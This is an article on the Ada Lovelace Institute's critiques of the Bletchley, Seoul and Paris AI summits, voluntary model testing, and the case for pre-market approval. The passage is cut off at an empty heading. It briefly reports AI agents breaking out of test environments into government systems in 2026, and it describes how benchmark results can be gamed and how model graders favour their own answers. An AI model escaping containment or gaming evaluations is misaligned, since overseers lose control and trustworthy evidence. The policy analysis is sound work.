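# The Ada Lovelace Institute's responses to the Seoul and Paris AI summits, 2024 to 2025

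## The Institute and the first AI summit

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research institute in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. From 2023 to 2025 it regularly criticised the international summits where governments and technology companies discussed AI safety. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Institute in early 2018 with eight partners, including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. techUK (2018) put the founding budget at £5 million. Nuffield still pays for most of the Institute's work, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* also lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation. The Institute describes itself as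 independent of government, universities and the private sector. This slightly overstates its independence, since the research council spends public money and techUK represents industry, but no AI developer is among the named funders.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's evidence comes mostly from social research and law. Its *Input to the Global Digital Compact*, a submission to a United Nations consultation, lists surveys of public attitudes, citizens' juries (in which members of the public deliberate on a question at length) and commissioned legal opinions. One jury, the Citizens' Biometrics Council, reported in 2021, and a 2022 legal opinion dealt with the European Union's AI Act. Researchers who work this way start with the people a system affects, which explains much of the Institute's later disagreement with the summits.

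Two directors led the Institute in this period. Francine Bennett, a data scientist and founding board member, became interim director in May 2023 to cover Carly Kind's maternity leave. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) gave December as the expected end date. Kind then left to become Australia's privacy commissioner, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, and Bennett stayed on. Gaia Marcus, a former civil servant who had led work on the national data strategy, took over in June 2024 (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). Associate directors Michael Birtwistle and Andrew Strait also spoke for the Institute. Strait had earlier managed internal ethics projects at Google DeepMind, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Andrew Strait*.

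The British government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The second took place in Seoul in May 2024, when Bennett still led the Institute. The Institute argued then that voluntary tests of AI models could not show that products were safe. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, where the Institute, by then led by Marcus, objected to a declaration that dropped earlier safety commitments.

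### Models, products and the frontier

Much of the argument depends on the difference between a model and a product. A foundation model is a single AI model that can do a wide range of tasks, and companies build many products on it. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, is a foundation model. Duolingo Max, a version of the language-learning app, is a product built on GPT-4. Duolingo decides what instructions the model receives, what the learner sees and who can sign up. Testers who put questions to GPT-4 by itself can find out whether it will help somebody make a weapon, but not whether the app teaches a schoolchild incorrect French.

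The first kind of testing is model evaluation, which means finding out what a model can do or tends to do, usually in a laboratory and apart from any product.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines "frontier" AI as, roughly, general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The models that qualify therefore change with every major release. GPT-4 qualified in 2023 but would not now. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, a post for the Institute two months before the summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) thought this changing membership made frontier AI a poor target for regulation. They noted that there was no agreed way to decide which models counted, and that some people in the industry maintained that no model then in use did.

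### What Bletchley produced

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration together with the European Union. It covers a wider range of risks than it is known for. The signatories acknowledged risks in housing, employment, health and justice, listed fairness, bias and privacy among the matters that needed attention, and called all of these critically important. But their plans for what to do next concerned only frontier models. They singled out deliberate misuse and loss of control, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies, but the declaration created no duties that one signatory could enforce against another.

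A smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies met on the second day to discuss testing. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China, which had endorsed the declaration, was not part of the group. In the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described the result as a historic agreement under which governments and companies would test models before and after release.

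The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session, records that participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests of the next generation of models, and agreed that such tests should take place both before and after deployment. It does not oblige any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date with a particular depth of access. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding. Earlier that year, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had made a more specific commitment to give early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. That commitment was also voluntary and not legally enforceable.

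Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, welcomed the testing agreement. But he told PoliticsHome, in *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*, that the government would have to act if it found something dangerous in a model, and that nobody had settled how.

The body that would do the British testing was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Sunak made out of an existing government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it would begin with four subjects:

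- abilities that could help criminals or other attackers, for example in cybercrime or in chemical and biological science;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and harm to privacy;
- the strength of the safeguards built into AI systems;
- abilities that might let a system escape human control.

The government planned to draw on existing research for its work on society, and it named the Ada Lovelace Institute, a critic of the summit's narrow scope, as one source.

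The same document says that the AISI was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The AISI's founders warned that evaluations might fail to find the full extent of a model's capabilities or to establish that its safeguards work. These limitations have mostly lasted. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one of the largest organisations of its kind in the world, with about 100 staff and £360 million of public money, which still has no regulatory power and receives no information about how companies train their leading models.

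### The case for a wider sense of safety

In July 2023, before the summit had a published agenda, the Ada Lovelace Institute was already pressing its own view in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a briefing with 18 recommendations. The briefing asked the government to adopt an "expansive" definition of safety and to set aside parliamentary time for a law on foundation models. It also proposed requiring developers to report on their models, and perhaps to notify the government when they began a large training run.

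In September, Davies and Birtwistle spelled out the Institute's definition of AI safety: keeping people and society safe from the whole range of harms that AI systems cause. They sorted these harms into four kinds. A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) matched each kind with a familiar problem in another industry and the rules that deal with it.

| Kind of harm | Example from AI | Comparable problem elsewhere | How regulators deal with it |
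|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A self-driving car crashes; a hiring tool discriminates | A medicine injures patients or does not work | Developers must supply evidence of safety and efficacy before sale |
| Misuse | Someone generates misinformation with a chatbot | Criminals launder money through banks | Banks must check customers and report, or face heavy fines |
| Supply chain | Poor labour practices; improper use of personal data | Nuclear workers face radiation | Strict limits on exposure |
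| Structural | Economic power gathers in a few companies | Gas and electricity supply adds to climate change | The energy regulator runs renewable and efficiency schemes |

The first row covers medicines, which need pre-market approval. A regulator can legally refuse a product's release until its maker has shown it to be safe and effective. The Institute used the comparison to argue that governments already know how to handle uncertain and complicated technologies, so they could not use AI's novelty as a reason to wait. It did not endorse every measure listed.

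Davies and Birtwistle argued against starting with the most powerful models, even if those are the ones that might do catastrophic harm, because risk does not simply rise with a model's abilities. It depends heavily on where people use the system. *Mission critical* pointed to reports that British public bodies were already using AI in benefit decisions, Home Office risk assessments and police facial recognition. None of these uses needs a frontier model, and someone can lose their income or liberty because of a mistake. A definition built around extreme risks would in practice leave every existing system outside international efforts.

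The government's own definition of AI safety was also broad. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* conceded that the term had no universally agreed meaning and suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", which would include nearly everything in the table. The dispute was about what the two-day summit should cover, and the government had a reasonable case. Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* that the meeting could not cover every safety issue and was right to focus on problems that had appeared suddenly, received little attention and needed international action. But she regretted the move from "foundation" to "frontier" models, because it put systems already in use outside any new rules.

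Davies and Birtwistle argued that no one had to choose between risks, because testing before release, clearer accountability for developers and a say for the public would help against many of them. They thought a narrow scope would hold back measures that everyone needed. I find this persuasive for liability rules or a duty to report, but less so for frontier safety, the work on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

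Tests for weapons knowledge need secret information that, as the AISI's founders pointed out, only governments hold. A regulator that is good at catching biased hiring tools will not gain the expertise for these tests from that work.

The Institute argued more bluntly for legislation. *Mission critical* found that regulators had statutory powers in every sector it examined, and that the authorities in those sectors did not treat voluntary standards as enough. The Institute wanted comparable powers for AI to demand information from developers, require independent audits before deployment, and settle who pays when something goes wrong. It also compared the government's one-off commitment of £100 million to the Frontier AI Taskforce over 18 months with the budget of the medicines regulator, which spent about £120 million a year and employed nearly 1,200 people.

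Davies and Birtwistle of the Institute welcomed voluntary commitments as a first step, provided that the government soon turned them into requirements, perhaps first through contracts with developers and then through law with strong penalties. Ministers were repeating that they would not "rush to regulate". Birtwistle replied, in his contribution to the Science Media Centre's collection, that more than a decade of research on the effects of AI already justified regulation, whatever remained unknown about the newest models. After the summit, Bennett told PoliticsHome that without legislation developers would lack the incentive to make AI safe and regulators would lack the powers to require it. She named the King's Speech and a data protection bill then before Parliament as immediate opportunities.

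### The communiqué of November 2023

On the first day at Bletchley, seven organisations and five individual experts issued a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). The other six organisations were the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The individuals included Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the signatories were known for work on discrimination, rights and corporate power. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience stands out because it is a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, and it evidently saw no conflict between that concern and calling for regulation of present harms.

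The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first. New laws should then require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, establish liability and redress, and let regulators impose sanctions. The signatories also wanted any new institute that might come out of the summit to examine AI systems where people use them, and to be willing to ask whether AI is the right tool for the job. Its research should be free of industry influence, and it should not let the need for more research delay measures, such as mandatory transparency, for which there was already enough evidence.

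They also acknowledged that only a small part of civil society had been invited, and that they could not represent the many communities that AI affects, particularly outside the Global North. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that the organisers planned a small meeting. The guest list in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 bodies under "academia and civil society", slightly more than the companies and industry groups, but a large share of the 46 are universities and research institutes. The list includes no trade union or consumer association, although Davies and Birtwistle had asked for both in September. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, told PoliticsHome that he was pleasantly surprised by the range of people and issues at the meeting.

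The communiqué's signatories wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Sunak repeated the homework metaphor in his closing remarks the next day, agreeing that nobody should rely on companies to mark their own. His solution was a government tester that companies would work with voluntarily, whereas the signatories wanted independent evaluators to have a right of access, on terms that regulators and researchers would set.

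## Seoul, May 2024: the case against relying on voluntary model testing

Six months after the Bletchley summit, model evaluation had become governments' main way of checking whether advanced AI was safe. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore each had an AI safety institute, and the European Union had given its new AI Office a mandate to evaluate the most capable models. On 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in its post *Safety first?* that these tests could not assure anyone that AI products were safe, and that the voluntary agreements behind them made the problem worse.

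The AISI had never promised such assurance. But the British government had no binding rules for advanced AI, so in practice it relied heavily on the tests.

### What a test of GPT-4 leaves out

Developers can game the tests. Evaluators mostly use benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of questions, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. If a developer trains a model on a benchmark's questions, the model may score well only because it has memorised the answers. Developers can also choose the tests on which their models do well. The Institute added that existing methods cover some risks much better than others and are particularly bad at detecting effects on minorities.

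The version tested may also differ from the version sold. For example, AISI staff might find that GPT-4 reliably refuses to insult people. Duolingo, whose language app Duolingo Max is built on GPT-4, might then write instructions that let the model play a rude waiter in a practice conversation, and OpenAI might update the model some months later. Learners would then be talking to a system that the AISI had never tested. The Institute warned that small changes like these can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. It called the risk a "bait-and-switch", but gave no example of a company doing this on purpose.

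Even if the two versions were identical, safety would still depend on the setting. A fluent adult who gets a wrong explanation of a French verb will probably notice, but a beginner will learn the mistake, especially if no teacher checks the work. Testers can find out how often this happens only by watching learners use the app. Testing a product where people use it, including its effect on them, is called context-specific evaluation. It also covers efficacy, which here means whether learners' French improves. The Institute considered this dependence on setting its most fundamental objection. Makers of drugs or car engines know fairly well how people will use their products, so their test results carry over to ordinary life, but the developer of a foundation model knows much less about how people will use it.

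The argument gives more reason to doubt a passed test than a failed one. If a model gives workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, testers can tell there is a problem without studying a particular app. The Institute accepted that laboratory tests and model-level safeguards were valuable, but it objected to treating a good result as proof that the products were safe.

The AISI's limited access weakened the tests further. Evaluators usually sent questions to a model through an API, the connection that outside software uses, and could not examine the training data. The Institute thought this made it very hard to judge whether a model had abilities nobody had thought to test for.

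### From medicines to pre-market approval

The Institute compared AI testing with the regulation of medicines. Drug companies may help design the measures used in clinical trials, but the regulator decides what evidence is good enough and whether the drug goes on sale. The AISI could neither stop a release nor attach conditions to it. The Institute likened this to testing drugs to standards written by the manufacturer, with no power to reject a drug. It concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute."

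Developers can fix flaws without a legal order, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, all under voluntary arrangements. A stronger objection to voluntary testing is that when a company and the testers disagree about whether a model is safe enough, the company decides.

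The Institute asked for four changes:

- The AISI should develop context-specific tests with the regulators of each sector. It could start with tools that the government was itself piloting, such as Red Box, an AI assistant for civil servants.
- The law should compel developers to give the AISI and regulators access to models, training data and documentation, including estimates of energy and water use and information on labour practices.
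- The AISI and regulators should be able to block the release of models or products that appear too unsafe, and to take unsafe products off the market. The Institute's example was voice cloning, which criminals were already using for fraud.
- Funding should match that of other safety regulators, which typically cost more than £100 million a year. Fees or levies on industry might pay for some of it.

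The third demand, a power to block products, is less strict than the comparison with medicines suggests. Under pre-market approval, the maker has to prove its case before it can sell the product. With a power to block, the product goes on sale unless the regulator finds a reason to stop it. The Institute used both ideas without choosing between them, although they would lead to very different systems.

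The Institute also claimed that the voluntary agreements were already failing, because three of the four major developers had not given the AISI the pre-release access it had requested. The post does not name the three and cites only "recent reporting". That April, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* had reported, largely from unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not provided such access and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not deny the report. He told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice, and that the company was working with the AISI on how to do it.

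The claim had some basis, but the Institute's word, "non-compliance", is too strong. The Institute listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having promised access, but not Meta. The Bletchley statement on testing was also too vague to show exactly when a company had broken its promise, and that vagueness is itself a good argument for legislation.

### The evidence in "Under the radar?"

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the research behind the post two months later, in *Under the radar?* (2024). The Institute reviewed the literature on evaluating foundation models and, between January and April 2024, interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. In May it had referred to conversations with "dozens of leading figures", including specialists in sectors such as pharmaceuticals, but the interviews for the report were with those 16 experts.

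That small sample is enough to identify the kinds of problems evaluators run into, but not how common they are, and some findings come from one or two people. The interviewees also disagreed about what an evaluation was. Two thought of evaluations as part of an audit, while another two thought of audits as a kind of evaluation.

The interviews and the literature raised similar concerns about benchmarks. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer considerably. A model that passes the bar exam may still fail at ordinary legal problems, or at the same problems in another format. Outside researchers sometimes get lower scores than the developers reported, and many developers do not publish enough about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test. Some interviewees thought the field had settled on its best-known benchmarks almost arbitrarily, because the big developers already used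 them.

Interviewees were more hopeful about red teaming, since testers can converse with a model over many turns, as real users do. But the method is slow and expensive, and for some subjects only a few people in the world are qualified to do it. One interviewee pointed out that testers checking whether a model will help with weapons know what to look for, while discrimination takes many forms and is harder to define in advance. This supports the Institute's complaint that testing favours certain risks. It also suggests that the AISI's early attention to weapons and cybercrime partly reflected what testers could measure.

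Some companies use AI models to write test questions or mark the answers. This is cheaper and lets evaluators cover many more models, but one independent evaluator said the results tend to be shallower. The researchers also cited evidence that models may favour their own answers when marking.

Interviewees also reported that a bad test result does not always change what a company does or whether it releases a model. Better tests would not solve that problem. The Institute wanted regulators to have new powers of scrutiny, possibly including a power to block releases.

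The report is more favourable to testing than the post. The researchers called evaluations a valuable tool, recommended investing more in them and were confident that effort and rigour could overcome many of the problems. They suggested keeping some test questions secret to prevent gaming, involving affected people in the design of tests, and certifying independent evaluators. Andrew Strait, the associate director, similarly said in IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that policymakers were right to see a role for evaluation, but that governing AI involved much more.

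The researchers also ranked three uses of evaluation by how workable they were at the time. Exploratory research, such as gathering evidence about which risks deserve attention, came first, followed by a regulator's investigations into a particular model or company. Compulsory testing or licensing before release came last. Two months earlier, the Institute had said that tests were meaningless without this kind of power.

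### What Seoul agreed

The summit met on 21 and 22 May. Governments adopted a declaration, with a statement of intent on the science of AI safety as an annex. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) dates both to 21 May. Governments also promised to support further editions of an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Safety still dominated the announcements, but the organisers had dropped the word from the event's name, and TechInformed asked whether they wanted to make room for other concerns.

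Sixteen companies made new voluntary commitments. The list in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* includes the big American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for its most capable models, explaining how it assesses severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. These commitments were more specific than anything companies had agreed to at Bletchley, but each company would set its own limits and judge whether it had kept to them.

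Ten countries and the European Union agreed to build a network of safety institutes that would make their work compatible. The AISI also announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", with partners including the Alan Turing Institute. techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit* describes the grants as funding research beyond the risks of individual models, into what happens when AI becomes part of larger systems and infrastructure. Computer Weekly mentioned deepfakes and cyber attacks among the subjects. The grants were the Seoul outcome closest to what the Institute had been asking for, but they funded only research, and their total budget was less than a tenth of what the Institute thought a proper regulatory system would cost each year.

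In the Guardian, Francine Bennett, still the Institute's interim director, welcomed the summit's attention to safety and its attempt to set norms, but objected to companies deciding for themselves what was dangerous and how to respond. Bennett wanted regulation, and institutions that would set limits on behalf of the people affected. This criticism fits the new frameworks, because they left every important threshold to the company selling the model.

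### Replies to pre-market approval

The Institute's own research supports one of the best arguments against requiring approval. If current tests cannot show whether a model is safe, a regulator has no sound basis for approving or refusing it. The Institute answered that regulators should get this power first, because companies will develop better tests once they need them to win approval. The history of medicines gives this some support. American law began to require evidence from well-controlled studies in 1962, which did a lot to make controlled trials standard. Until better tests exist, however, an AI regulator would have to turn away useful products or approve them on weak evidence.

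It is also unclear what the regulator would approve. A medicine comes with a stated use, while companies build thousands of different products on a model like GPT-4. Approving the model alone would mean judging its safety without knowing how it will be used, which the Institute says is impossible. Approving every product would overwhelm the regulators. A workable system would have to require approval only for dangerous uses, such as an app advising hospital patients, and perhaps not for a language-learning app like Duolingo Max. The Institute's plan to involve sector regulators is a step towards such a system, but in May 2024 it did not say which uses should need approval.

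Requiring approval could also strengthen the largest companies, because OpenAI or Google can pay fees, fund trials and wait for a decision more easily than a start-up can. The Institute counts the concentration of economic power among the harms of AI, so it needs a way to address this, such as lower fees for small firms.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against a law requiring independent tests on the BBC on 6 December 2026. He said that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone, since companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. The Institute had argued in 2024 that Britain, with nearly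 70 million people, was a big enough market to set conditions of entry, although it should try to align them with American and European rules. Neither side has shown how companies would respond. American developers still sell in the European Union despite its AI Act, but that market is more than six times as large as Britain's.

A British ban would do little about models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make a model work), because anyone can download and run those models. Approval at the point of sale also comes too late to prevent accidents inside the developer's own systems. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, as MPs noted in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The Institute's comparison with medicines does not help much with this risk, since a drug cannot leave the laboratory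 by itself. Rules to prevent such accidents would have to cover training and internal use.

### Access and the law in 2026

The AISI still depends on goodwill, some of which it lost in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the AISI. The American government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

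The White House dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models. If these included the September releases, the public had already been using them for almost three weeks.

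This bears out the Institute's warning that voluntary access is fragile. In 2024 the Institute worried that companies would put their commercial interests first, but here the pressure came from a foreign government, a source it had not discussed. A British access law would have left the companies caught between two governments. Such a law could still have made testing a condition of selling in Britain, which would at least have given the companies a reason to press Washington for a quick review.

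In November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came close to the Institute's 2024 position. They found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents or action when official and company assessments differed. *Safety first?* had already raised three of the ten gaps they identified: legal powers of access, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs also wanted controls on training and internal use, which the Institute had not asked for in that post.

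Ministers have not settled on an answer. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee's chair in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government is considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. The Institute has kept up its campaign. In August 2025 it proposed five tests for a British AI bill, again using aviation and pharmaceuticals as models, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank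 says* (2025).

American states have moved faster, mostly by turning the kind of promise that companies made in Seoul into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, a first among the states according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases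 a model.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the powers the Institute wanted. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. The European Commission can demand access to run its own evaluations, and can effectively block a model by requiring its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act still differs from medicines regulation because a developer can put a new model on the European market without first getting the Commission's permission.

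## Paris, February 2025: a weaker declaration and new public-interest projects

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, which France chaired with India. Safety was no longer the main subject. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists five themes: AI in public services, jobs, innovation and culture, public trust, and how countries should govern AI together.

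The AI Action Summit's joint text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its signatories wanted to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries, keep AI safe and trustworthy, and encourage innovation without letting a few companies dominate the market. They also wanted AI to be good for jobs and environmentally sustainable, and its international governance to be better coordinated. The practical measures were modest: a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effects on work.

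The declaration covered safety in one short paragraph. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks to reliable information. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the main worries at Bletchley. They also left out the international scientific report on AI risks, which governments in Seoul had promised to keep supporting and whose 2025 edition was already out.

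In Seoul, governments had agreed to work out at what point the risks of a frontier model would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. Transformer's *Leaked* pointed out that the Paris text contained no such thresholds and no plan for setting them. The text did not cancel the promises that companies had made in Seoul, so governments neglected the earlier safety work but did not reject it.

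The AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The list includes China, India, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or Britain, the country that started the summits.

### Why Britain and the United States refused

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025) also reported that Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day.

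This explanation fits the text, which is vague about governance and hardly addresses security. The declaration covers only civil uses of AI, but so did the earlier summits' texts, and governments still discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons at Bletchley. Many people nevertheless suspected that Britain was following Washington. A Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little room to do anything else, and that American companies might stop working with the AISI if Britain seemed too restrictive. A government source denied that Britain was trying to please the Americans.

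The American government gave less of an explanation. JD Vance, the vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments, clearly meaning China. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), many observers thought the declaration's references to inclusive AI and digital divides had ruled out an American signature anyway, given the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes.

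Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, told the Guardian that Britain's refusal to sign the declaration went against "the vital global governance that AI needs". Her criticism fits poorly with the Institute's low opinion of the declaration, since signing would have committed Britain to very little. The better argument for signing was that it would have kept Britain in a process it had begun and might still improve.

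### Marcus's three criticisms

The Institute first criticised the declaration before the organisers released it. The week before the summit, Transformer had published a leaked draft dated 30 January. On 10 February, UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* reported the Institute's complaints about the text. Marcus repeated them about the final version, in almost the same words, in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The final version is nearly identical to the draft, so the early comments apply to it as well.

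Marcus said that governments had failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits, and the missing risk thresholds support this criticism. Marcus also objected that the declaration contained no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harm. That is true, but the Bletchley and Seoul declarations had none either, so Paris was not a step backwards on accountability. The European Union did take a step backwards just after the summit, when it abandoned a proposed directive that would have helped people seek redress for harm caused by AI.

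The third criticism was of a growing gap between the safety the public expects and what governments do to regulate. The Institute's own surveys can be used to test this, at least for Britain. The first covered more than 4,000 adults in November 2022, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). NatCen, a social research organisation, ran the second in November 2024 on a panel recruited by random sampling, according to its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. In the second survey, 72% of the 3,513 respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The figure in the first was 62%, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

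A ten-point rise between samples of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Modhvadia, in *How do people feel about AI?*, notes that the first survey covered Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom, but Northern Ireland has less than 3% of the UK population, far too little to explain the rise. The researchers also interviewed extra people from groups that surveys often miss. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) lists these as people with low digital skills or low incomes and people of Black or Asian ethnicity.

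However, the question was about comfort, and people can say that laws would reassure them without being willing to give up much for those laws, such as early access to a useful product. The survey also took place in one country before the Paris summit, while Marcus was talking about governments in general.

There is good evidence for both halves of the gap in Britain. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*), but Labour ministers had still not introduced it when the Institute polled the public again in late 2025. In that poll, 89% supported an independent AI regulator (*Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies*, 2025). The Institute published the 72% figure six weeks after Marcus's comments, and the figure supports them well.

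### What the Institute welcomed

The Institute liked two projects launched at the summit. One was the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, a forum for companies and other organisations involved in making AI. Marcus credited it with proposing a future in which people use AI sustainably. Its members had agreed mainly to talk and work together. The summit's other environmental measure was the energy observatory, which would collect data. The Institute had already published a blog post whose title warned that more data on AI's climate impact "won't save us from inaction".

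The other project was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, meaning AI built or funded for broad public benefit. It planned to open up good datasets, pay for open-source tools and measure AI's effects on society and the environment. Marcus hoped projects like this would give governments an alternative to "paying extortionate rent to a few large companies for a generation".

Her support depended on Current AI having enough money and real independence, which meant drawing on many funders so that no company could capture it. It would also have to be open about its aims and how it spent its money and time. Marcus accepted that "public interest" could mean many things, but did not want it to lead to "public interest washing", in which a company uses the phrase to make ordinary commercial work look good. Andrew Strait, also of the Institute, expected funders to pull the foundation in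 different directions, and thought much would depend on who sat on its board and steering committee. Strait also warned that large companies could profit from open-source projects, as they had before by using volunteers' work to build their own closed products.

These worries were sensible, because technology companies were among the founders. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) describes a $400 million investment from the French government, other governments, charitable foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) converts this to €387 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives the target as $2.5 billion over five years.

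Progress since then has been slow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, put total commitments at just over $400 million in July 2026, hardly more than at the launch 17 months earlier and about a sixth of the target. France had contributed €100 million. The foundation had only just started spending, so it is too early to judge its results. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who used to run AI strategy at Mozilla, stressed that the backers were funders, not investors.

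That removes the danger of a funder demanding a financial return. But a company that gives money can still influence which projects a foundation chooses, or discourage it from building something that competes with the company's products. France provides roughly a quarter of the commitments, so Current AI does not depend on a single company and comes close to meeting Marcus's condition on varied funding.

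Current AI's small size is a bigger problem for anyone hoping for an alternative to the large developers. Just before the summit, French president Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in data centres and other AI projects in France. Current AI's commitments are less than 0.5 per cent of that.

### Computing Commons and the voucher problem

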